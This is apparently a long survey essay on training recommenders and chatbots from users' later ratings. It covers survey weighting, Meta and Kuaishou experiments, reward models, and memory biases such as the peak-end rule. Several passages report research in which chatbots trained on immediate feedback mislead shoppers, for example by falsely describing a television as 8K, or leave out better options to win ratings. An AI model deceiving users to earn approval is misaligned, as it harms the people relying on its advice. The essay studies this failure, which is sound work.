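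Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the claim on chatbots that give advice. Their main example is a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution and has to ask a store's chatbot which models have it. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper rates the chatbot when the conversation ends, before buying a television and finding out whether it has 8K. The rating depends on how the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation. Training then rewards the chatbot for making people optimistic, whether or not they have reason to be.

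To state this precisely, Liang and colleagues first define how well things go for the user after the conversation:

U = Σ γᵗ × rₜ

Here rₜ is how good step t is for the user, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. They then define two ways of estimating U:

- The foresight value is the U that the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the U that a separate model of the world predicts, and that model never sees what the chatbot said.

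Suppose a television is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot persuades the shopper that a 4K set is 90% likely to have 8K. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. An honest answer would have led the shopper to buy nothing, which is worth 0 on either measure. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest answer when feedback is based on foresight, but lower when it is based on hindsight.

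Waiting for thousands of people to buy the wrong television would be slow and would harm them, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. A language model plays the shopper, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The world model then generates the outcome, such as whether the television had 8K, and a judge uses it to decide which of two chatbots gave the better service. The simulation can contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't exploit them because nothing it says affects the simulated facts.

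The experiments covered an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. In each conversation the user chose among three options, which differed in price and in eight features that only the chatbot could see. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, played both the user and the judge and simulated the outcomes. The chatbots were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained on 10,000 comparisons for each setting.

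The researchers measured how well the user had really done with a score they call true utility. In one test, the simulated customer required 8K resolution, which two televisions had, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a television that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a third set, at $1,010, and described it as 8K although the information the chatbot had didn't include the set's resolution. The customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended the set at $1,438.

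In the marketplace, a Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average rating of 0.97 from simulated users, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. When the small chatbot model also simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately, true utility was still 0.12. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility for restaurants and courses.

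### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their Llama-3-8B chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked one of the chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

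| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

At the end of the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. Once they knew the outcome, they rated one more than a full point higher than the other. For this kind of advice, the later judgement was clearly better informed. A company that collected only the earlier ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served its customers better, and might even have chosen the other.

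The result has limits. The feedback used in training came from AI judges. In a separate check on ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people for each, the majority's preference matched the AI judge's every time, which is reassuring, but the sample of scenarios is small. Each purchase also either met the requirement or didn't, whereas a holiday or a university course can succeed in some ways and disappoint in others. Finally, the researchers gave participants the requirement they were shopping for.

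Participants also received the hindsight within a single session, typically about five minutes long, rather than after living with a television for a month. The study therefore isolates the effect of learning a fact from the forgetting and changes of mood that come with real delay. It strongly supports the value of information but provides little evidence about the ratings people would give weeks later.

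Even with hindsight, people may not learn everything that matters. Liang and colleagues describe a simulated shopper who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot had two on its list, at $950 and $770, but mentioned only the $950 one, which the shopper bought. It met the requirement, so the shopper knew of no reason to complain. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as what a user lost by following a recommendation, and by that definition the shopper's regret was $180. But people can report only the losses they discover. A system trained on their reports could learn to leave out the better option instead of lying about the worse one.

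People see more of a recommendation's consequences if they wait longer to judge it, and Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains. If the person has seen N steps of what followed, their comparison of two outcomes can be wrong by at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference. With weekly steps and γ = 0.9, that is 59% after four weeks and about 6% after 26. These are worst cases. Most of the consequences of a dinner recommendation, for example, come the same evening. The bound accounts only for error from consequences the person hasn't yet seen, not for error from misremembering what happened or blaming good advice for bad luck.

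### Whether the later judgement should prevail

Suppose someone spends Friday evening laughing at silly videos. On Sunday they give the evening two stars out of five, because they had meant to read a novel. They have learned nothing new about the videos since Friday, but they are in a more serious mood, and they can disapprove of the fun without giving it up because they have already had it. They did enjoy the videos, and it isn't obvious why their preferences on Sunday should decide what they watch next Friday.

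The model by Kleinberg and colleagues can't settle this, because it assumes an answer. They treat System 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences, though they acknowledge that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets. In their formula, an item that only System 1 wants has no value. This assumption greatly affects the result. With v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.75 and p = 0.8, the person watches four items that only System 1 wants and ends up with a net value of 4. If each of those items gave half a unit of real pleasure, the net value would be 6. If each gave a full unit, it would be 8, and the person would have lost nothing by staying.

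A person's later judgement of a recommendation can also depend on when they make it. Someone who leaves a secure job on an assistant's advice might be miserable after six months and delighted after three years. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as the degree to which a person still supports how things went, judged by the preferences they have at the end. The paper uses a single fixed end date for simplicity, but notes that one could instead require approval over a whole period. It acknowledges that such choices involve value judgements that need more study.

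Defenders of later ratings can reply that ratings can take pleasure into account. People asked "Was it worth your time?" can weigh the fun they had against the sleep they lost, and many would say that a silly evening was worth it. A question about goals would instead favour their more serious preferences. Watch time can't distinguish enjoyment from compulsion, since it rises with both.

In many cases, the earlier self would agree with the later one. The shopper who discovers that their new television is 4K wanted an 8K set all along, and is now applying the same standard with better information. The guest who hopes the host will move the chips disapproves of eating them even while eating. Following the later judgement in these cases gives the earlier self what it wanted.

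This reply doesn't cover Friday and Sunday, where the person's standards have changed but their information hasn't. Being better informed gives the later judgement authority only when information explains the disagreement. The third premise is therefore sound for bad purchases, misleading news and impulses that people disown at the time, but unconvincing as a general rule about a person's earlier and later tastes. A service could partly separate these cases by asking people, along with their rating, whether the item was what they expected. It could also let people decide in advance which kinds of recommendation they want their later ratings to govern.

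Even where later judgements should take priority, minimising regret is the wrong aim. Kleinberg and colleagues note that someone who never visits a service never regrets using it. Their model also allows for content that is both more valuable and harder to put down. Suppose p rises from 0 to 0.5 and v rises with it from 3 to 3.5. On average, the user now watches one more item than they wanted to, but their net value rises from 8 to 9. A service that removed everything with any risk of regret would leave this user worse off.

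### The case for trusting behaviour

When people say one thing and do another, what they say may be wrong. A star rating takes a second to give, far less than an hour spent watching, and may reflect the kind of person the rater would like to be. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had noticed that actions requiring more time or effort tend to be more useful for predicting who will come back. Long comments tend to be more predictive than short ones, and saving a post or following its author is particularly predictive.

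Signals that take little effort to give are also easier to abuse. Some people report or block posts to make them less visible to others, so some platforms limit the influence of these signals. Spammers can fake behaviour such as clicks too, but a real person would have to spend a lot of time to fake a sustained interest in something.

Ranking by predicted engagement also brings people back. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds in roughly chronological order, and over the next three months these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological timeline since 2016, and in a later analysis this group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. Several companies told the workshop that such effects lasted for months or years, so novelty can't explain them. Cunningham estimates that ranking by predicted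 engagement increases daily users by between 1% and 9% in the long run.

Returning to a service is a kind of retrospective judgement. Someone who opens an app on Tuesday knows how Monday's session left them feeling, and decides to return before seeing anything tempting in the feed. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, System 2 makes this decision. A company that ranks for retention could therefore argue that it already follows people's later judgement, and that it gets this information from every user every day instead of from the few who answer surveys.

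Ratings also have faults, which strengthens this argument. In Cunningham's experience, survey answers mostly agree with engagement, and people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Waiting a week to ask them helps only if they learn in the meantime that it was false. Cunningham and colleagues also report that companies, which write the questions, can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

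Newer work supports the view that personalised ranking gives people something they want. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, cites experiments on YouTube, Spotify, Google News and other services in which recommendations led people to consume more. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations* describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains over a bestseller list, although some gained much more than others. But economists usually infer such gains from what people choose, so a purchase that someone later regretted can still count as a benefit. According to the Netflix study, recommendations also influence choices, so anyone who infers preferences from those choices has to allow for that influence.

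### How far the evidence for behaviour goes

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter compared the companies' normal ranking with chronological feeds, and none tested a feed ranked by later ratings. The normal ranking also combined engagement with measures of quality, such as penalties for clickbait, so the result can't be attributed to engagement alone. Other kinds of feed may do well too. In a two-month experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers tested a feed that gave less prominence to the most prolific posters and to posts likely to be toxic. The feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

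Retention is also a very coarse judgement. In the example with invented numbers, the user keeps coming back whether a visit is worth 8 or 1, and leaves only when the value falls below zero. This is less of a problem across a large population, because people with better things to do will leave sooner. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore advise platforms to track how many people use the service as well as how long they stay. But platforms still can't tell from the total which of Monday's two hundred videos were worth watching, and some people return mainly because their friends are there.

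Retention can also take a very long time to change. Facebook removed many of its quality measures for a random group of users, and after a month they were viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube gave less prominence to videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. Users might have been able to say within days that they had a low opinion of clickbait. If so, ratings given afterwards would give a company early warning of changes in retention. Some platforms at the workshop had found that at least one of their survey measures was related to long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

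Changes in ranking seldom have much effect on how satisfied people are, which is awkward for supporters of ratings. When Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. Effects on broader outcomes such as well-being were usually below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. If even large changes do so little, a company might reasonably ask what it would gain by giving up viewing time.

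Averages can hide larger effects, since an average change of 1% could be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. Diet videos that most people can watch without harm may be very bad for someone with an eating disorder. The companies in these experiments also weren't choosing items by how people would rate them weeks later, so the results don't show how much satisfaction a feed that did this could add. They do suggest that finding out would take a very large experiment.

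On this evidence, behaviour is a good guide to whether people prefer a personalised feed to an unsorted one, but a much poorer guide to which of two engaging items they will be glad to have seen. Ranking systems constantly have to make that second choice. Ratings address it directly, but they are scarce, so a service that wanted to follow its users' later judgement would have to predict nearly all of it, mostly from behavioural data.

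## Turning a small number of ratings into a signal for every recommendation

A feed has to score hundreds of candidates whenever someone opens it. Most of them are new to that person, so they can't have been rated yet. Ratings are also rare for the items people have seen. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that viewers respond to fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. At this rate, a user who had watched 7,417 videos, the average in the Kuaishou sample mentioned earlier, would be expected to answer less than one questionnaire.

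People don't give ratings much more often at work. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's engineers use. The 372 developers in the sample sent it about 36,000 messages and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 replies, or 0.6%.

A service can still use a small number of ratings by predicting the ones it never received. To do this, it has to choose whom to ask, correct for some people being more likely to answer than others, train a model on the ratings, and use the model's predictions in its ranking. The choices it makes at each step affect whose judgement the feed follows.

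### Choosing whom to ask

The simplest method is to ask users for a rating after randomly chosen views. If a service asks after one view in 200, someone who watches 400 short videos a day gets two questions a day, while someone who watches 20 gets one every ten days. The average rating therefore describes the typical view rather than the typical user. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey at Meta that reduced this imbalance by sampling active and less active users separately.

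Services also differ in which views they ask about. Kuaishou asks only once someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that people have seen some of what they rate. Videos that people skip sooner never receive a rating, so the model has to predict how people would have rated them. Meta's survey could appear whether the person had watched the video or skipped it. This covers more of the feed, but some answers come from people who saw very little of the video.

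A service that collects retrospective ratings could ask about anything a person saw in the past week. It might ask more often about the videos they watched longest, because a low rating for those would conflict most with their behaviour. If it is ten times as likely to ask about a long watch as a short one, it should give each answer about a long watch one tenth the weight of an answer about a short one when averaging.

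### Correcting for who answers

The same kind of weighting can correct for people who don't answer the survey. Suppose 100 people watch a video. Eighty like it and would rate it 5, and the other 20 dislike it and would rate it 1, so the true average is 4.2. But only 5% of those who like it answer the survey, compared with 20% of those who dislike it. The service receives four 5s and four 1s, and the raw mean is 3.0.

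If the service knows these response rates, it can multiply each answer by 1 / (probability of answering). Each answer from a pleased viewer then stands for 20 people, and each answer from a displeased viewer stands for 5:

weighted mean = (4 × 20 × 5 + 4 × 5 × 1) / (4 × 20 + 4 × 5) = 420 / 100 = 4.2

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Its weakness is that the service can't see who is pleased, so it has to estimate each person's probability of answering from what it does record, such as age, activity and how many surveys they have answered before. If pleased and displeased viewers look the same in those records, the service will estimate 8% for everyone, every answer will have the same weight, and the mean will stay at 3.0.

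Weighting also makes the result more sensitive to individual answers. If one of the four pleased viewers pressed 1 by mistake, the weighted mean would fall from 4.2 to 3.4, while the raw mean would fall from 3.0 to 2.5. Bakhshi and colleagues trim the most extreme response probabilities for this reason. Trimming generally makes estimates steadier but adds some bias.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes TikTok's method, which uses two models. The first predicts whether a person who sees a survey will answer it, and one of its most important inputs is how many surveys they have answered before. The second predicts their answer, and its training gives more weight to answers from people who seldom respond.

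Yu and colleagues tested the second model on answers to a survey that asked whether people liked a video. They compared pairs of videos, one whose viewer had answered "I don't like it" and one whose viewer had given another answer. The model predicted a higher chance of dislike for the first video in 74% of pairs without weighting and 77% with it, while random guessing would get 50%. For the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely, weighting raised the figure from 71% to 86%. The test could include only people who answered, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts the opinions of people who never answer. In live use, the weighted model reduced the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate by 3.5%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people answer at random, which this kind of weighting can't fix.

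### Borrowing from other people's ratings

A correct average still doesn't tell a service what a particular person would think of a video. Suppose someone has rated two woodworking videos, both 5, and the average rating across all users and topics is 3.5. Predicting a 5 for another woodworking video would rely too heavily on two answers, since the same person might have given a 4 on another day, but predicting a 3.5 would ignore those answers entirely.

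The standard solution, which statisticians call pooling, is to combine the two. It requires two further numbers. One is the noise variance, which measures how much a person's ratings vary within a topic. The other is the spread between topics, which measures how far a person's real opinion of a topic tends to be from the population mean. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the spread, also a variance, is 0.25. If the person has given n ratings on the topic with a mean of m, then

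estimate = (n × m + k × 3.5) / (n + k), where k = noise variance / spread = 1 / 0.25 = 4

For the two woodworking ratings, this gives (2 × 5 + 4 × 3.5) / 6 = 4.0. The population mean counts for as much as four of the person's own ratings, so their own verdict outweighs the crowd's only after more than four ratings:

| Ratings of 5 on the topic | Predicted rating | Weight on the person's own ratings |
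|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 20% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 4 | 4.25 | 50% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 67% |

If a service ranks by predicted ratings and most users have rated a topic once or never, it mostly puts other people's ratings above each user's own behaviour. At Kuaishou's response rate, someone would have to watch about 50,000 woodworking videos to rate five of them.

Pooling also affects how quickly a person can get rid of a topic. Suppose a service removes topics with a predicted rating below 3. Someone who rates a betting video 1 has a predicted rating of (1 + 14) / 5 = 3.0, so the service keeps recommending betting videos. A second rating of 1 lowers the prediction to 2.67, and the service removes them. If opinions varied more between people and topics, with a spread of 1 instead of 0.25, the first rating of 1 would lower the prediction to 2.25 and be enough to remove them.

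A designer could give people's own ratings more weight than is statistically optimal. Predictions would be less accurate on average, and one careless tap could remove a topic that someone enjoys, but people would see their ratings take effect. This seems worthwhile for betting videos, since losing a topic one enjoys is a small harm compared with repeatedly being shown something one has asked not to see.

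### Keeping a few answers from being lost among the clicks

Large services predict ratings with neural networks, which can learn much subtler patterns than an average rating for each topic can capture. But when a network trains on both ratings and behaviour, its data includes at least 10,000 views for every rating, so the views determine nearly everything it learns.

Li and colleagues at Kuaishou added a small set of parameters to the ranking model for learning from questionnaire answers. Answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" update only these parameters. The main ranking task can use what they have learned, but clicks and viewing times can't overwrite it. A further training objective then shifts the main ranking towards videos that people called satisfying and away from those they called unsatisfying.

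In a seven-day live test across two parts of the service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. These changes are small, but they were measured against a ranking system that Kuaishou had already refined heavily, and the answers that produced them made up less than 0.01% of the data.

### Meta's interest survey

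In January 2026, Meta described a similar system for short videos on Facebook, called the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model. Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, converts each one to a yes or a no, and trains a small model to predict the converted answers.

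The inputs to this small model include the main ranking model's predictions, such as whether the person will like or share the video. The small model can learn from few answers because the main model has already learned a great deal about users and videos. Because these inputs are predictions of behaviour, behaviour still shapes the predicted rating. If two videos have the same predicted reactions, the small model can tell them apart only through its other inputs, which describe the user's behaviour and interests and the video's content.

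Meta compared the model with the rule it had previously used to infer people's interests:

| | Earlier rule | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| True matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos were true matches. A rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rule. The new model is a real improvement but is still wrong about more than one video in four.

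Meta now gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost in the ranking and demotes those with low predicted interest. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention improved too, without giving a figure.

### Asking people whether they will come back

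Bakhshi and colleagues, also at Meta, tried a different question in a paper for a 2026 conference on social media. Immediately after a video, some users said how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Others answered either the question about interests or "Was this video worth your time?" The surveys ran in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, and each received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers.

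The researchers then checked which answers helped predict whether a person would come back to watch videos the next day. A model given the person's recent activity, the video's topic and other information was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised its accuracy to 83%. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Neither of the other questions made a significant difference.

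For live use, the team trained a model to estimate the probability p that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely". It changes a video's ranking score as follows:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus.
- If p is below 0.38, the video gets a penalty that grows as p falls.
- If p is in between, the score stays the same.

The team set the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would deserve the boost. It set a target of 60% for demotions, so about 40% of demoted videos could be ones the user would have returned for. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose 0.03%, reports of content fell 1.4%, and "not interested" feedback fell 2.6%.

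Meta asks both of its survey questions when viewers have only just seen the video, so neither collects retrospective ratings. The question about interests collects in-the-moment ratings, and the question about returning collects forecasts. Someone still watching at two in the morning can answer either one honestly without yet knowing how they will feel at work. Weighting, pooling and prediction would still be useful for later ratings, because they work the same way whenever people answer. However, a later survey would probably get even fewer answers, and each would take longer to reach the model.

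### Engagement by another route

Bakhshi and colleagues present the question about returning as better than the alternatives because it predicts retention. One could object that this still selects for engagement. People can truthfully say they are very likely to come back for videos they wish they could stop watching. If a company tries a dozen questions and keeps the ones that best predict retention, it will tend to drop any question that reveals people returning to things they regret. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns against this kind of reasoning and urges companies to question whether engagement, short-term or long-term, is a suitable stand-in for user value.

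Bakhshi and colleagues have evidence that their survey measures more than engagement. The answers share little information with likes, comments and other behaviour, but this is weak support by itself, since the same would be true of random answers. The fall in reports and "not interested" presses is more convincing, because it suggests that the survey helped the service find disliked videos that its ordinary signals had missed.

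The objection is still right about which measure takes precedence. People's answers about returning and about whether a video was worth their time had a correlation of 0.63 when averaged for each user and type of content. The two answers can therefore differ considerably, and a company that uses only the question about returning favours retention whenever they do. Kuaishou's check on its questionnaire raises a similar problem. Li and colleagues treated the answers as valid partly because satisfied viewers also watched and liked more than usual, but ratings are most useful when they differ from behaviour.

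A company could avoid the problem by choosing its question for other reasons, such as whether the answers match what people say in long interviews, and accepting that the answers may predict retention less well. None of these live tests shows how much a company would lose by doing this. Engagement rose along with survey ratings at both Meta and Kuaishou, so neither company had to give up viewing time to follow what its users said.

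### Ratings or comparisons

Developers of AI assistants face the same shortage of human judgements, and they often ask people to compare two outputs instead of rating one. The Bradley-Terry model, the rule that turns these choices into a reward model's scores, uses only the difference between two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 73%, and it is the same if they score 12 and 11. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether someone valued both options or regretted both.

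Comparing a person's ratings with each other removes differences in how people use a scale. A strict user might rate two videos 2 and 3, while a generous one rates them 4 and 5, but both prefer the second video. Kuaishou turns its questionnaire answers into pairs for training, since a ranking only needs to put items in the right order. But a person who has rated only one item hasn't compared it with anything.

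*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' reactions to chatbot replies into four levels, from outright rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). Its reward model is trained on the order of the levels, without assuming that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 3 to 4. For each reply, the model estimates the probabilities that the user's reaction will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, then adds them to 1 to get a score. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6.

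The larger version of this model was trained on about 186,000 reactions. On a hard test of whether reward models can pick the better answer regardless of style, it did so 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On a more general test, it scored 86.0%, while the best conventional model scored 95.1%. Graded reactions can therefore replace comparisons for some purposes, but not yet for all.

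### Which action a rating is about

A model has to divide a rating of a whole evening or month among the things that happened in that time, which machine-learning researchers call credit assignment. It can do this by comparing ratings of many different periods. Suppose someone rates an evening of 20 cooking videos 4, and an evening of 10 cooking videos and 10 celebrity quarrels 3. If an evening's rating is the average of its parts, the quarrels must be worth 2, since (4 + 2) / 2 = 3.

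The calculation fails if the rating depended on something it leaves out. The person may have disliked the second evening because it ended at two in the morning and they lost sleep, but the calculation would attribute the low rating to the quarrels. A model could learn to separate the two effects by comparing evenings that differ in length but not in content, though this takes many more ratings. The simplest remedy is to ask people what they were unhappy about.

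Even when feedback arrives within seconds, it can be unclear which action prompted it. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone published in 2009, lets a person train a software agent by signalling approval or disapproval while it acts. By the time the person responds to one action, the agent may have taken several more, so TAMER divides each signal among the recent actions according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. A rating given after a week has far more possible causes, and a service that spread it across everything it had recommended would learn very little about any one item.

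People also judge an action against what they have come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the paper that introduced a method called COACH. In their experiment, people training a virtual dog responded to the same behaviour more favourably if the dog had been improving than if it had been getting worse. COACH therefore treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour:

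feedback ≈ value of the action − value of what the agent usually does

Suppose an assistant usually finds flights worth 3 to its user, then finds one worth 4. The user is pleased and gives feedback of about +1. A year later the assistant usually finds flights worth 4.5, and the same flight gets about −0.5. A system that pools the two ratings will rate the flight as unremarkable, and a company that tracks average ratings may think its assistant has stopped improving. COACH used immediate feedback, so it is uncertain how strongly this applies to ratings given weeks later, but someone looking back over a month with an assistant will surely also have expectations of it.

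### What people write to chatbots

Since few people press the rating buttons, several research groups have looked for judgements in what people write next. Nam and colleagues used a language model to find positive or negative feeling in developers' follow-up messages. The model found some in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times the share of replies that received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and its labels matched those of human readers 75% of the time. But when Peng and colleagues classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 82% expressed no clear view of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

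Researchers disagree about how useful these reactions are for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a stronger model rewrite replies in light of users' complaints about them, then trained smaller models on the rewrites. One of these models, Vicuna-7B, scored higher on a set of short questions after this training (6.68) than after training on the stronger model's fresh answers to random prompts (6.37). On longer and harder questions, it scored lower (24.5 against 28.9). Simply training the model towards replies that users had praised and away from those they had criticised left its score on the short questions unchanged at 6.09 and lowered its score on the hard ones from 26.0 to 21.3.

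Praise was a particularly poor guide. The messages before it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users were praising the chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. Liu and colleagues also assumed that feedback always refers to the latest reply, though they acknowledge that people sometimes want to correct an earlier one.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback helps more than such results suggest. They asked models to improve replies from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. An AI judge, which researchers often use to compare two replies, frequently missed the improvement. When only the reply revised with the complaint had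 fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

These results are less reliable because an AI model also judged which problems had been fixed. Human checkers agreed with it closely on artificial errors but only weakly on real conversations. The two papers also tested different things. A complaint can help a model repair one reply without teaching it to give better replies to other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 47.9% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is describing their own diet, and the original recipe may have been fine for most people. Pooling complaints across users would therefore mix personal taste with real mistakes.

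A small number of misleading reactions can badly distort what a reward model learns. When a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request, the user often complains. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of their data. Without this correction, their smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising when a refusal was the better answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

Mistaking politeness for praise can be just as harmful. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, gave a small language model shopping tasks for simulated users and trained it every night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased them. In one experiment, the software that classified the users' reactions sometimes labeled "thank you so much for trying" as praise. In three of five runs, the model almost stopped buying anything after the first night, when it had trained on one to three failed attempts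 with polite replies mislabeled this way.

Kongsilp then made the software learn only from clear verdicts, which protected it from bad lessons. For two weeks, four of five runs did nearly as well as runs that learned from the true outcomes, scoring 53 to 60 against about 63. But there were too few clear verdicts to learn from, and by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, while the runs with true outcomes stayed at about 62.

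In a further experiment, the model handled requests from simulated customers who couldn't see whether it had changed their booking or order. The software classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it counted as successes were failures for which the customer, unaware of the failure, had sincerely thanked the model.

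## Errors people make when they rate the past

A customer may rate an assistant highly for a booking without knowing that it never went through. That customer would change the rating on learning the truth. People who know all the facts also make mistakes. They may remember an evening by its last ten minutes, blame good advice for bad luck, or give a documentary five stars because they want to be someone who enjoys documentaries.

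Some of these errors cancel out when a service averages enough ratings, and others don't. A rating is the sum of three parts:

rating = considered opinion + bias + noise

Noise is as likely to raise a rating as to lower it, while bias pushes in the same direction every time. If b is the bias and s is the standard deviation of the noise, the typical error in the mean of n independent ratings is √(b² + s²/n). With b = 0.5 and s = 0.8 on a five-star scale, the errors are:

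| Ratings averaged | Error from noise | Error from bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Averaging a hundred ratings removes about nine tenths of the random error but doesn't reduce any bias they share. If a user gives everything one star too many, asking that user again will repeat the error, but across a million users the errors of generous and strict raters largely cancel out.

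### How people remember an experience

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent years comparing how people feel during an experience with how they rate it later. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe a study in which people read someone else's discomfort scores, one for every five minutes of an experience such as listening to loud drilling, and judged the whole episode. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the only difference is five more minutes of discomfort. The average of the worst moment and the last moment gives the same verdict:

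- 2, 5, 8 scores (8 + 8) / 2 = 8, and the discomfort adds up to 15.
- 2, 5, 8, 4 scores (8 + 4) / 2 = 6, and the discomfort adds up to 19.

People tend to judge a past experience by how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. In one study, peak and end together explained 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and the length of the episode explained only another 3%. The tendency to ignore length is called duration neglect.

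Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose extra pain for themselves. Thirty-two students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. When the students had to pick one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a replication. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The students were comparing two experiences from the same hour, so a service can't remove this error just by asking for comparisons instead of ratings.

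Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the effect on patients by randomly assigning 682 of them to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one that ended with the instrument resting still for up to three minutes. The gentler ending lowered pain in the final minutes from 2.5 to 1.7 out of 10 and patients' later rating of the whole procedure from 4.9 to 4.4, a real but small effect. The average pain during the procedure predicted the later rating better (a correlation of 0.56) than the worst moment (0.44) or the last few minutes (0.33). Duration hardly predicted it (0.10).

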